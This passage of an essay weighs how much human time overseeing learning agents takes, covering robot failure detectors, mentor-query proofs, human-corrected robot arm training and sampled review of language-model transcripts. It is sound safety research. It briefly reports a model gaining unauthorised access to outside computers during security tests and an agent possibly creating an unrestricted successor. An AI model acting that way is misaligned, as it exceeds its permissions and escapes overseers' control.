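where μ is the average estimate, σ is their spread, and α and β are weights. With ten training levels, including the spread improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. This is a serious limitation because a player in mid-jump cannot avoid the lava. A person called one step before the fall would be able to watch it but not prevent it.

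Detectors for robot arms also perform unevenly in new conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) changed the objects, lighting, clutter and instructions, then measured how well a standard detector predicted failed runs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one real-robot policy, the detector scored 0.41, while a rule that predicted failure every time scored 0.73. If its alarms were right at least as often as chance, a detector scoring 0.41 would miss roughly 70 per cent of failures. This estimate is rough because the published score is an average over nine alarm thresholds. Training and calibrating the detector on altered scenes raised its score to 0.54, still below 0.73.

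The detector had only a few dozen real runs to learn from, and it did better in other tests. On a second real-robot policy, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure, and the improved version scored 0.81. In simulation, both versions beat always predicting failure. The same type of detector can therefore be useful with one policy and do worse than always predicting failure with another, and designers may not find out which until the robot meets the new conditions.

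Even in the best results, some failures go undetected. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an alarm that goes off only when the observation is unfamiliar and uncertainty about the next action is high. It predicted 91 per cent of failures. In a run of 100 million steps, the careful Pong agent would attempt about 1,000 catastrophes, and an alarm with the same miss rate would fail to call a human for about 90 of them. Requiring only one of the two signals catches more failures but causes more false alarms, and the paper suggests this version where a failure could endanger people.

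Common calibration methods don't solve this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* sets its thresholds using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and ten in the real world. Successful runs can show how often an alarm would sound needlessly, but not how many failures it would miss, because they contain no failures. With ten runs, the standard method also cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11, and the guarantee holds only if later runs resemble those ten.

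Other systems detect trouble reliably but late. In simulation, Li and colleagues' progress trigger, at its best settings, was at least 96 per cent accurate on each of four tasks, with failed and successful runs weighted equally. But they acknowledge that the trigger responds only after a failure has begun to show, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same limitation for its own monitor and offers no formal guarantee of detection. Xie and colleagues warn that if an agent first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may wrongly judge that state reversible, leaving the agent stuck without calling for help.

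### What scripted overseers leave out

Experiments with a scripted overseer don't measure waiting time, because the overseer answers immediately. Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees a reward as soon as it pays for it, and they acknowledge that keeping a person on call is itself costly.

Scripted overseers also tend to make either no mistakes or unrealistically simple ones. The four simulated trainers in the study by Erskine and colleagues were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and the system learned how far to trust each one. These trainers were more realistic than a perfect overseer, but their errors were random, whereas real people tend to miss the same difficult cases. Even with independent errors, combining these four trainers' answers improves accuracy only slightly. On a single right-or-wrong question, the best possible weighting of the answers is correct 91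 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best trainer alone. Combining answers takes four times the labour, but it helps when nobody knows in advance which trainer is best.

The choice of tasks can also make a scripted overseer look more effective than a human would be. In their simulations, Li and colleagues used a trained robot policy as the expert and picked four tasks in which that policy could consistently recover from the robot's failures. On a real task, a human will sometimes take over when recovery is no longer possible.

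Scripted overseers also don't get tired, so their answers are as good after thousands of queries as they were at the start. Muraleedharan and Anamika argue that their rule is easier on people than random asking because it spreads its queries evenly, but no people took part in their experiment.

Selective asking could partly offset human error, because catastrophes would make up a larger share of the cases a person sees. If the careful Pong agent's system sent a person 100,000 queries that included 910 of the agent's 1,000 attempted catastrophes, an attempt would appear in about one of every 110 queries, instead of one of every 100,000 observations. But in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30 per cent of targets that appeared at a similar frequency. At that miss rate, the person would block 637 of the 1,000 attempts, whereas a perfect scripted overseer would block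 all 910 sent for review.

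## Proofs about how rarely an agent can ask

Several papers since 2020 have tried to prove that an agent can stay safe while asking a human mentor for help less and less often. A proof can cover every environment that satisfies its assumptions. An experiment can show that a rule for asking worked on the tasks tested, but not that the agent will call a person before every catastrophe in a run of 100 million steps. The papers count questions and assume that the mentor answers at once, so their results are not yet estimates of the hours a person would spend on oversight.

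### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues, whose agent either acts alone or asks a mentor, model training as a series of T steps. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A small risk at every step lowers a product of survival probabilities far more than it lowers the average reward that most learning theory studies. If every step carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of surviving 100 million steps is about e^(−100), which is practically zero. A 99 per cent chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of about one in 10 billion per step.

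The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality people can observe only whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus its own, so a regret of 0.02 means the agent is two percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The mentor's own mistakes don't count as regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better to avoid the application.

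The goal of these proofs is to show that both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as runs get longer.

### Why rare questions can be too few

Their first theorem shows that if any algorithm asks questions on a share of steps that shrinks to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if situations arrive at random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

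The proof constructs a hard case in which each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1 and the agent has two possible actions. The line is divided into a large number f of equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f). L limits how quickly risk can change between neighbouring situations. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

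The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions, or the agent could ask once in each. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of steps, because narrower sections make each wrong guess less dangerous. If there were as many sections as steps and L were 1, an agent that guessed wrong every time would still survive with a probability of at least 61 per cent.

Suppose the run has 100 million steps, L is 1, the agent asks 1 million questions and the line has 2 million sections. Even if the agent never asks twice in the same section, half of the sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong in half of those. It therefore takes about 25 million wrong actions, each with an average one-in-8-million risk of catastrophe, so it survives with probability e^(−25/8), or about 4 per cent. If it instead asked 10 million questions in the same run, a tenth of its steps, on a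 line of 20 million sections, it would survive this particular trap about three times in four. The near-certain catastrophe in the theorem is thus a limit that runs approach as they get longer and the agent asks on a smaller share of steps.

### A rule that works under two assumptions

The trap depends on the safe action following no pattern, which is unlikely in an office building. Plaut and colleagues' positive result rules out such traps by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy to match every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "stop if the stairs are closer than a certain distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule stops at the farther of two distances and continues at the nearer. The trap allows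 every pattern, so the VC dimension of its class of policies grows with the number of sections. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the proof also assumes that situations are not too concentrated in a few places. It doesn't need that assumption if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

The second assumption is that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor showed a safe action in situation x′, the extra risk of copying it in situation x is at most

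L × distance between x and x′

Neither assumption is enough alone. The trap satisfies only the second. With only the first, one wrong action could be fatal even in a situation that looked familiar, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible in general.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives equal weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the mentor's class.
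2. At each step, with probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and checks what action that policy proposes.
4. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
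5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Multiplying the two gives the bound on regret. If situations have n dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

A delivery robot's situation might have five dimensions: two for position and one each for speed, heading and the height of its load. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, but the relevant number of dimensions, n, may be smaller if a few features capture everything that matters for safety.

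### What the bounds allow in 100 million steps

The table shows the values of these formulas at 100 million steps, again without constants and logarithms. The last column uses a newer bound from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

| Dimensions (n) | Questions | Share of steps | Regret | Questions, newer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 million | 4.6% | 0.002 | 1 million |
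| 2 | 16 million | 16% | 0.03 | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 27 million | 27% | 0.07 | 10 million |
| 5 | 43 million | 43% | 0.19 | 22 million |
| 10 | 65 million | 65% | 0.42 | 43 million |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks a question on about two-thirds of its steps. Answering at the speed of the Pong overseers would take 14,300 hours, compared with 22,000 for judging every step. The share of steps with a question eventually approaches zero, but it falls to 1 per cent only after a trillion steps with one dimension and 10^84 steps with ten.

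Regret grows with the number of dimensions because familiar situations become harder to find. For a one-dimensional run of this length, the algorithm's settings allow about 460 mistakes, each with a risk of at most one in 215,000 if L is 1. In ten dimensions they allow only two or three mistakes, but each could carry a 17 per cent risk, because the algorithm can limit its questions only by treating quite different situations as similar.

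These figures are upper bounds, so an easier environment or a better algorithm might need far fewer questions. But the constants could make the bounds much worse. One term in the bound on questions grows with the range of situations raised to the power n, so doubling that range in ten dimensions multiplies the term by 1,024. Restoring a single factor of ln T, which is about 18, raises the ten-dimensional regret bound above 1, the maximum possible regret, which makes the bound uninformative.

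But an agent that followed this algorithm would ask about as often as the table shows. It asks at random with probability p, however well it is doing, and the formula sets p to 4.6 per cent in one dimension and 65 per cent in ten.

### Environments where actions have lasting effects

The first model evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so a robot that drives into a dead end is not penalised for getting stuck if it then does what the mentor would do there. The model also gives the agent no goal apart from avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* removes both limitations. Actions can change the environment permanently, nobody resets it, and the agent has to earn rewards. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total. If an agent does something on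 the first day that permanently reduces the reward it can earn, its regret therefore grows on every later day.

The proof reuses the earlier result. An agent can get less reward than the mentor by choosing worse actions in its current state, or by reaching worse states than the mentor would have. The second kind of loss is harder to control, so the proof counts it as a catastrophe if the agent drifts into states that the mentor would probably have avoided. An algorithm that avoids every catastrophe covered by the assumptions must avoid this one too. If rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step and the algorithm's total extra risk over the run is at most R, its lost reward is at most (T + 1) × R.

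The algorithm never uses the rewards. It earns nearly as much reward as the mentor by acting much as the mentor would, so it isn't guaranteed to do better.

The newer bound on both lost reward and questions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). It allows fewer questions than the earlier bound because the analysis uses the fact that one policy in the class, the mentor's own, always matches the answers. If the agent asks on a share p of steps, the limit on its mistakes is now proportional to 1/p instead of 1/p². Over 100 million steps, the agent could lose 1 per cent of the maximum reward with one dimension and 43 per cent with ten.

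The paper calls these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. It suggests giving the agent recorded demonstrations at the start, since otherwise the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. It also acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because the agent must observe the complete state of its environment and measure similarity perfectly, which no practical novelty detector can do.

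### An agent with a lot to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts by considering every environment a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is now a large number chosen by the designers. After receiving good rewards for a long time, the agent believes it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying something new.

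Two triggers hand control to a mentor. The safety trigger does so for one step whenever the agent's estimate of its future reward, a weighted average in which later rewards count less, falls to −1 or lower. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on. No reward exceeds 1, so its estimate is at most

1 × (1 − q) − L × q = 1 − (L + 1) × q

This reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to justify calling the mentor.

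The random trigger lets the agent find out what the mentor can achieve. At step t, if no mentor is already in control, one takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and stays for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. At step 100 million with γ at 0.99, the calculation is:

length of a mentor's turn: 18.4 / 0.06 = 307 steps

chance of a turn starting: 100,000,000^(−1/3) = 0.00215 per step

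average gap between turns: about 463 steps

mentor's share: 307 / (307 + 463) = 40 per cent

At one step per second, the mentor would steer for about five minutes, then have a break of nearly eight minutes on average. The mentor's share of steps is higher earlier in training and averages about 47 per cent over the whole run. The share at a given point in training would fall to 1 per cent only after some 160 trillion steps. It also depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. At step 100 million, it is 6 per cent with γ at 0.9 and 87 per cent with γ at 0.999.

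Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to prove that their agent learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor. A schedule with less mentor time might work in practice. They also allow trusted computer programs to serve as mentors, in which case much of this time would require no human work.

The safety trigger has a separate limit. The expected number of times it fires is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the weight that the agent's initial beliefs gave to the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it does grow with L, and strong protection needs a very large L. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent will never be the first to cause an event, leaving that to a mentor if it happens at all, provided that

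L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant. Nobody has to write this program or even know what the event is. But each extra bit in the description of a danger doubles the L required, which also doubles the limit on safety calls.

This is why the result is compatible with the impossibility theorem. In the trap with 2 million sections, a separate coin toss determines the dangerous action in each one, so a program to recognise dangerous actions would generally have to be about 2 million bits long, and L would have to be around 2 to the power of 2 million.

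The guarantee requires only that the mentor know something safe to do, whereas an overseer who blocks actions must recognise every dangerous proposal. But the approach has serious drawbacks. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and the agent avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

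Their work builds on Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks possible models of the world by how strongly it believes them, keeps just enough of the top ones to account for, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and plans for the worst case among them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's result in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin.

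Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor approaches zero, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. But they don't show how quickly deferring becomes rarer, so nobody can calculate the hours of oversight from their proof. Ebtekar and Cohen add that an agent with such broad beliefs may take longer than any computable function allows to become confident that nothing bad will ever happen. Their own proof avoids this problem by relying on predictions about the near future.

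### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut study an agent with no mentor. It has an existing policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it can either follow that policy or abstain. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0.

Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that follows its policy on the first step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss. Caution also provably can't always succeed. If every situation is far from what the agent knows, the agent can't safely find out whether its policy works, and the best it can do is abstain every time.

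The algorithm draws a boundary around the most familiar situation, at a distance of ln T, and always abstains beyond it. It divides the inside into small cubes. In each cube, the agent follows its policy until the results show that this is harmful, then always abstains there. It still makes mistakes inside the boundary, but the boundary, together with the assumption that rewards change gradually, limits how bad they can be. The algorithm would therefore not be acceptable for a danger that must never occur.

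The price of needing no human time is lost reward. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on regret is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (share of situations beyond the boundary)

In one dimension, the first term is about 215,000 for a run of 100 million steps, but the full version multiplies this by (ln T)^(n+1), which brings it to 73 million. An agent that abstained at every step would lose at most 100 million, so the guarantee is only slightly better than doing nothing. In ten dimensions it is far worse. If a real robot takes 30 per cent of its steps in corridors beyond the boundary, the second term alone comes to 30 million.

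### Fewer questions when mistakes are affordable

Results from ordinary classification show how much of this cost comes from the threat of irreversible harm. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that sorts incoming questions, such as customer enquiries, into categories. For each question, the system can either pay an expert for the right category or guess for free. A wrong guess costs more than asking the expert, but its cost is limited.

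Their most cautious method represents each enquiry as a point. If a new point lies within the region spanned by earlier points that the expert put in one category, the system uses that category. Otherwise, it asks the expert. The total cost grows as (ln T)^d, where T is the number of enquiries and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about 18 for 100 million enquiries in one dimension, compared with the millions of questions in the catastrophe models.

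The saving comes from stronger assumptions about the enquiries, not from tolerating mistakes, since this method never guesses wrong. The enquiries must be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and each category must occupy a region without dents or holes. An agent in training breaks the first condition, because the situations it meets change as its behaviour changes. Réveillard and colleagues point out that an adversary could defeat any such system even in one dimension by always choosing a point midway between the nearest known examples of two categories. The system would then have to either keep asking or keep guessing with a constant chance of error.

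Tolerance for mistakes becomes important when there are many dimensions. At d = 20, (ln T)^d is far larger than the number of enquiries in a run of 100 million, so the cautious bound is useless. For this case, Réveillard and colleagues let the system guess. If the enquiries form well-separated clusters, it can ask until it knows roughly where the centre of each cluster lies, then assign every new enquiry to the nearest centre. For N equally common clusters, the number of questions is proportional to N ln N, which is about 460 for 100 clusters, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers runs of at most e^d enquiries, so a run of 100 million needs at least 19 dimensions. Saving that much of the expert's time justifies misfiling an occasional enquiry, but not guessing where a mistake could be catastrophic, as it could for a robot at the top of a staircase.

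## Measurements from robots trained on real hardware

When a robot is trained on real hardware, the human time spent on oversight can be measured with a clock. For games, that time is estimated by multiplying frames by seconds, and proofs give only the number of questions. A physical arm can't be sped up like a simulator, and a person usually stands beside it while it trains, so the length of the run is the time that person spends. The runs are also short enough to observe from start to finish.

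### How an operator corrects a robot arm

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL, which several later systems build on. Before training, an operator spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect examples of finished and unfinished tasks. These examples train a classifier that rewards the robot when it succeeds. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

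During training, the robot acts on its own while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, steers it out of trouble and lets go. The system stores each corrected step both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each store. If the demonstration store holds 5,000 steps and the experience store holds 50,000, the robot trains on a correction 11 times as often as on one of its own steps.

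Luo and colleagues trained robots in 12 skills, including inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Eleven took between 1 and 2.5 hours each, and fitting a timing belt took six. The total was just under 24 hours, including pauses and computing time. The robots then succeeded in all 100 trials of every skill. Without human corrections, a robot given 200 demonstrations inserted the memory card in only 48 per cent of trials and never assembled a car dashboard.

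Luo and colleagues gave no live corrections for one skill, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. They considered corrections impractical for such a fast movement and used 30 demonstrations instead.

The operator's takeovers were long at first, then became shorter and rarer until the intervention rate, measured in time steps and averaged over 20 episodes, reached zero. The operator was still watching the robot at that point.

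### Automating the corrections

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, steers the arm back if it strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the system switches them off permanently.

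AutoSERL learned six tasks to a perfect score in a total of 154 minutes, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. The objects started in the same place every time, and a person still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Without the recovery rule, the steering rule sometimes led the arm into positions where it got stuck, and the robot learned less well than it did with no corrections.

*UniIntervene* uses a learned estimate of how close the robot is to finishing. When the estimate stops rising for long enough, the system guides the arm towards a promising state from a memory of past interventions.

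*UniIntervene++* adds a scheduler that learns during training which of three controllers should move the arm. One is the policy in training. Another steers towards a point on a successful demonstration. The third, called CodePolicy, follows a plan for the task using ready-made movements and the positions of objects as estimated from camera images. The scheduler learns to maximise

task reward − charge for using automated help − charge for time taken

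The scheduler also has to leave the policy unassisted for regular stretches to measure how much the policy can do alone. This formula has no term for danger. A person can override all three controllers, but the scheduler cannot call that person.

The researchers compared four methods on one robot arm, using five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The table gives the averages.

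| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

The middle column counts only the steps on which a person moved the arm. With UniIntervene++, the operator and software together corrected the robot on 56.04 per cent of steps, and software made nearly all of those corrections. With HIL-SERL, the operator corrected the robot on a slightly smaller share of steps.

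Much of that help came from CodePolicy, a program that already had a plan for the task. The robot's success rate fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed it. Choosing among the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave success rates of 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 per cent for the learned scheduler. The paper doesn't report how much human work went into preparing the plans, and the intervention rate doesn't include it.

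Intervention rates also vary between experiments with the same method. Both UniIntervene papers used the same model of arm, and three of their tasks have the same names. On these tasks, HIL-SERL's operator had control for an average of 37 per cent of steps in the earlier paper and 60 per cent in the later one. UniIntervene's figures for the tube (15.8 per cent) and the whiteboard (10.9 per cent) are identical in both papers, so the later paper may have reused the earlier measurements. Differences between operators or set-ups could therefore explain some of the gaps in the table, though probably not a fall from 54 per cent to below 1 per cent.

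AutoSERL did much worse here than in its own tests. In the ring task, for example, the gripper sometimes closed without grasping the ring, and AutoSERL steered it along the demonstrated path until a person stepped in.

### Time in control and time in the room

The longest UniIntervene++ run, on the ring task, lasted 131 minutes. A person had control for 0.30 per cent of the steps, which comes to

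131 × 60 s × 0.0030 = 24 s

A human override was available throughout this run, but it is useful only if someone is watching and ready to use it. Oversight therefore took 131 minutes of a person's time, about 330 times as long as the person spent in control. In the towel task, the intervention rate was 0.00 per cent, but the person would still have had to stay for the whole run.

The comparison used matched training budgets, so the lower rate made the operator's work lighter but did not shorten the shift. It may also have made the remaining work harder to do well, because someone who acts for 24 seconds in two hours is watching for rare events. AutoSERL's shorter runs save time more clearly, since even an operator who stayed throughout would spend 83 fewer minutes on the six tasks in total.

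*Q-OIL*, which encourages a robot to explore around people's corrections, also reports human effort as a share of steps. This share was 18.1 per cent in a task where two arms put a bottle into a backpack, compared with 25.2 per cent for the best competing method, and 10.7 per cent in a pouring task, compared with 23.8. In the backpack task, the number of takeovers fell by 53 per cent, from 36 to 17, but time at the controls fell by only 28 per cent because each takeover lasted about 50 per cent longer. Neither figure measures the supervisor's total time in the room, which included putting the bottle and backpack back after every attempt.

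### What would let the operator leave

An operator in these experiments may have to reset the task, judge whether an attempt succeeded, free a stuck robot and stop a dangerous movement. Software can already do much of this. HIL-SERL judges success with a classifier and resets some tasks with a scripted movement, and UniIntervene++ frees a stuck robot in most cases. Stopping dangerous movements is the hardest job to automate, because software can't tell from a robot's lack of progress whether it is about to do harm.

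None of these studies reports removing the operator and counting the accidents. A safer test would keep the operator and record the reason for each takeover and whether the automated system would have acted in time. The published intervention rates don't show how often the operator was needed for safety, because they combine takeovers for danger with takeovers for slow progress.

Such a test would need to be long, even with a perfect record. The five UniIntervene++ runs lasted less than 11 hours in total. If no dangerous movement had needed a person in 11 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every 3.6 hours, by the same 95 per cent calculation that applies to a blocker's test set. Ruling out a rate above one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without any such movement.

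According to UniIntervene++, people took over mainly in the early stages, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. That would favour using a human operator only for the first part of a run. But the Pong agents kept attempting catastrophes after they had mastered the game, because they were still learning, and a robot's policy might do the same.

A program that predicts when a person would step in is not yet a good substitute for a safety watcher either. The Q-OIL paper describes one built from records of real supervisors, which bases its predictions on whether the robot's progress has stalled. On new data, it identified 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 17.5 per cent of the interventions it predicted were correct. Its precision was twice that of random guessing, but the program was still far too unreliable for the job.

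Fixed hardware limits work without anyone present. The controller in HIL-SERL limits how hard the arm can push, so that the robot can safely try random actions, and the single-arm robots in Q-OIL can't leave a set region of space. Such limits protect against dangers that designers can describe as a force or a position, but they wouldn't keep an arm from tipping over a beaker of acid within its reach.

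### One person for several robots

If a robot can stop and wait safely, its overseer can help other robots while it waits. If each robot needs a person 0.77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, one person would in theory have enough time for about 130 robots (1 / 0.0077), but some would need help at the same moment. The table shows how often at least two robots would need help at once, using the average rates from the UniIntervene++ experiments.

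| Robots per person | Rate of 0.77% | Rate of 14.29% | Rate of 54.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006% of the time | 2% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 15% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 80% | Almost always |

These figures are optimistic for robots that start training together, since most would need help early on. Staggering the starts would spread the demand. The calculation also leaves out the overhead of switching between robots.

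Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study how to divide a few people among many robots that share one policy. Each person can help only one robot at a time, and a correction to one robot helps train them all. The robots learn by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but the problem of dividing attention is the same. The researchers measure the result as return on human effort:

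(M / N) × total reward of all robots / (1 + total steps of human help)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Apart from the 1, which prevents division by zero, this is the average reward per robot divided by the average time each person spends helping. If two people give ten robots 999 steps of help and the fleet earns a reward of 5,000, the return is 0.2 × 5,000 / 1,000, or 1. It would still be 1 if the two people had also waited on call for a week. Like the intervention rate, this measure leaves out the time people spend waiting.

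When several robots need help at once, the system ranks them and sends each free person to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. People stay with a robot for a minimum time so they don't keep switching. The researchers' own ranking normally puts failed robots first, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those at risk of failing. A failed robot stands idle until someone resets it, while one at risk continues under its own policy.

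This order makes sense when a failure requires only a reset. If a robot could fall onto a visitor, one about to fall would need help before one that had already fallen. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical fleet might instead aim to minimise failures. Such a fleet would also need its robots to pause while they wait for help, and a robot that can't pause safely would effectively need its own overseer.

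"Fleet-DAgger: Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision" presents a method that, in simulations with 100 robots, achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods it was compared with. In a physical experiment, two people supervised four robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed blocks. That is only two robots per person, so evidence for much larger fleets comes mainly from simulation.

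### From minor hazards to catastrophic ones

The typical accidents in these experiments are a tilted memory card, a dropped ring or an arm stuck against a drawer. The robot can fail hundreds of times, and the failures are useful training data. The results are good evidence of how long it takes to teach a robot a short skill, and of how much routine correction can be handed to software. They are much weaker evidence about preventing catastrophes, because operators in these experiments are allowed to let the robot fail.

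The operators in these studies mostly intervened to help the robot make progress, so the intervention rate can't be used to work out the catastrophe ratio or how many catastrophes a person would have missed. A robot might need no help with its task for hours and still make one movement that a person must stop.

The runs were also short compared with the training that made oversight look infeasible. The ring task took 82,000 steps, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of a 100-million-step run. At the same speed of about ten steps per second, 100 million steps would take 2,700 hours. A person would have to be present throughout, even if the robot needed them for only 0.77 per cent of the time, or 21 hours.

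## Sampled review and automated monitoring in language-model training

Unlike a robot arm, a language model can be trained without a person nearby. In each episode, the model receives a written task, produces a transcript of its reasoning and actions, and earns a reward from a grading program. A person can read the transcripts a week later, read only a few of them, or leave the reading to software. This takes far fewer hours than constant watching, but it can prevent only harm that hasn't happened by the time of the review. Harm can often happen sooner when the model uses tools, for example to run code or open web pages, because those actions can reach other computers during the episode.

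### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a fraction p of a run's episodes contain a harmful act, such as the model deleting files that have nothing to do with its task. The calculation is the same as for a blocker's test set: someone who reviews n random episodes finds at least one harmful act with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3/p. If one episode in 10,000 is harmful and each review takes five minutes, this comes to

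30,000 × 5 min = 150,000 min, or 2,500 hours

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of harm in a run of one million episodes.

| Harmful share of episodes | Harmful episodes in the run | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 260,000 | 22,000 |

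The number of reviews needed depends on how common the harm is and barely on the length of the run. Thirty thousand reviews give about the same chance of finding a harmful episode in a run of one million episodes as in a run of 100 million, whereas watching every episode would take a hundred times as many hours in the longer run. The last row is an exception because the sample covers a quarter of the run. The rule of 3/p would give 300,000 reviews, but reviewers who never read the same episode twice need somewhat fewer.

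In the run of a million episodes, reviewing 30,000 would find only three of the 100 harmful ones on average. It would also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If reviewers find three, the true rate could be anywhere between one in 48,000 and one in 3,400. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 finds, which at this rate means reading almost the whole run.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful act they read. If they missed 30 per cent, as people did with the rarest targets in the 2005 search experiment, they would need 43,000 reviews and 3,600 hours for the same 95 per cent chance.

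Continuous sampling can catch a new behaviour fairly early. Suppose that on day 20 the model starts doing something harmful in one of every 1,000 episodes. Reviewers who read 1,000 new episodes a day have a 63 per cent chance of seeing it within a day and a 95 per cent chance within three. This requires 83 hours of reading a day, or about ten full-time reviewers.

The formula also assumes that every episode has the same chance of selection. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. It found three, but the search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A fourth incident later turned up in that set, so reading more of the original 141,000 would not have uncovered it.

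### Which harms can wait for a review

Reviewing an episode after it ends cannot block harmful actions during it. This is acceptable if someone can undo the harm or if it stays inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that developers can wipe and restart.

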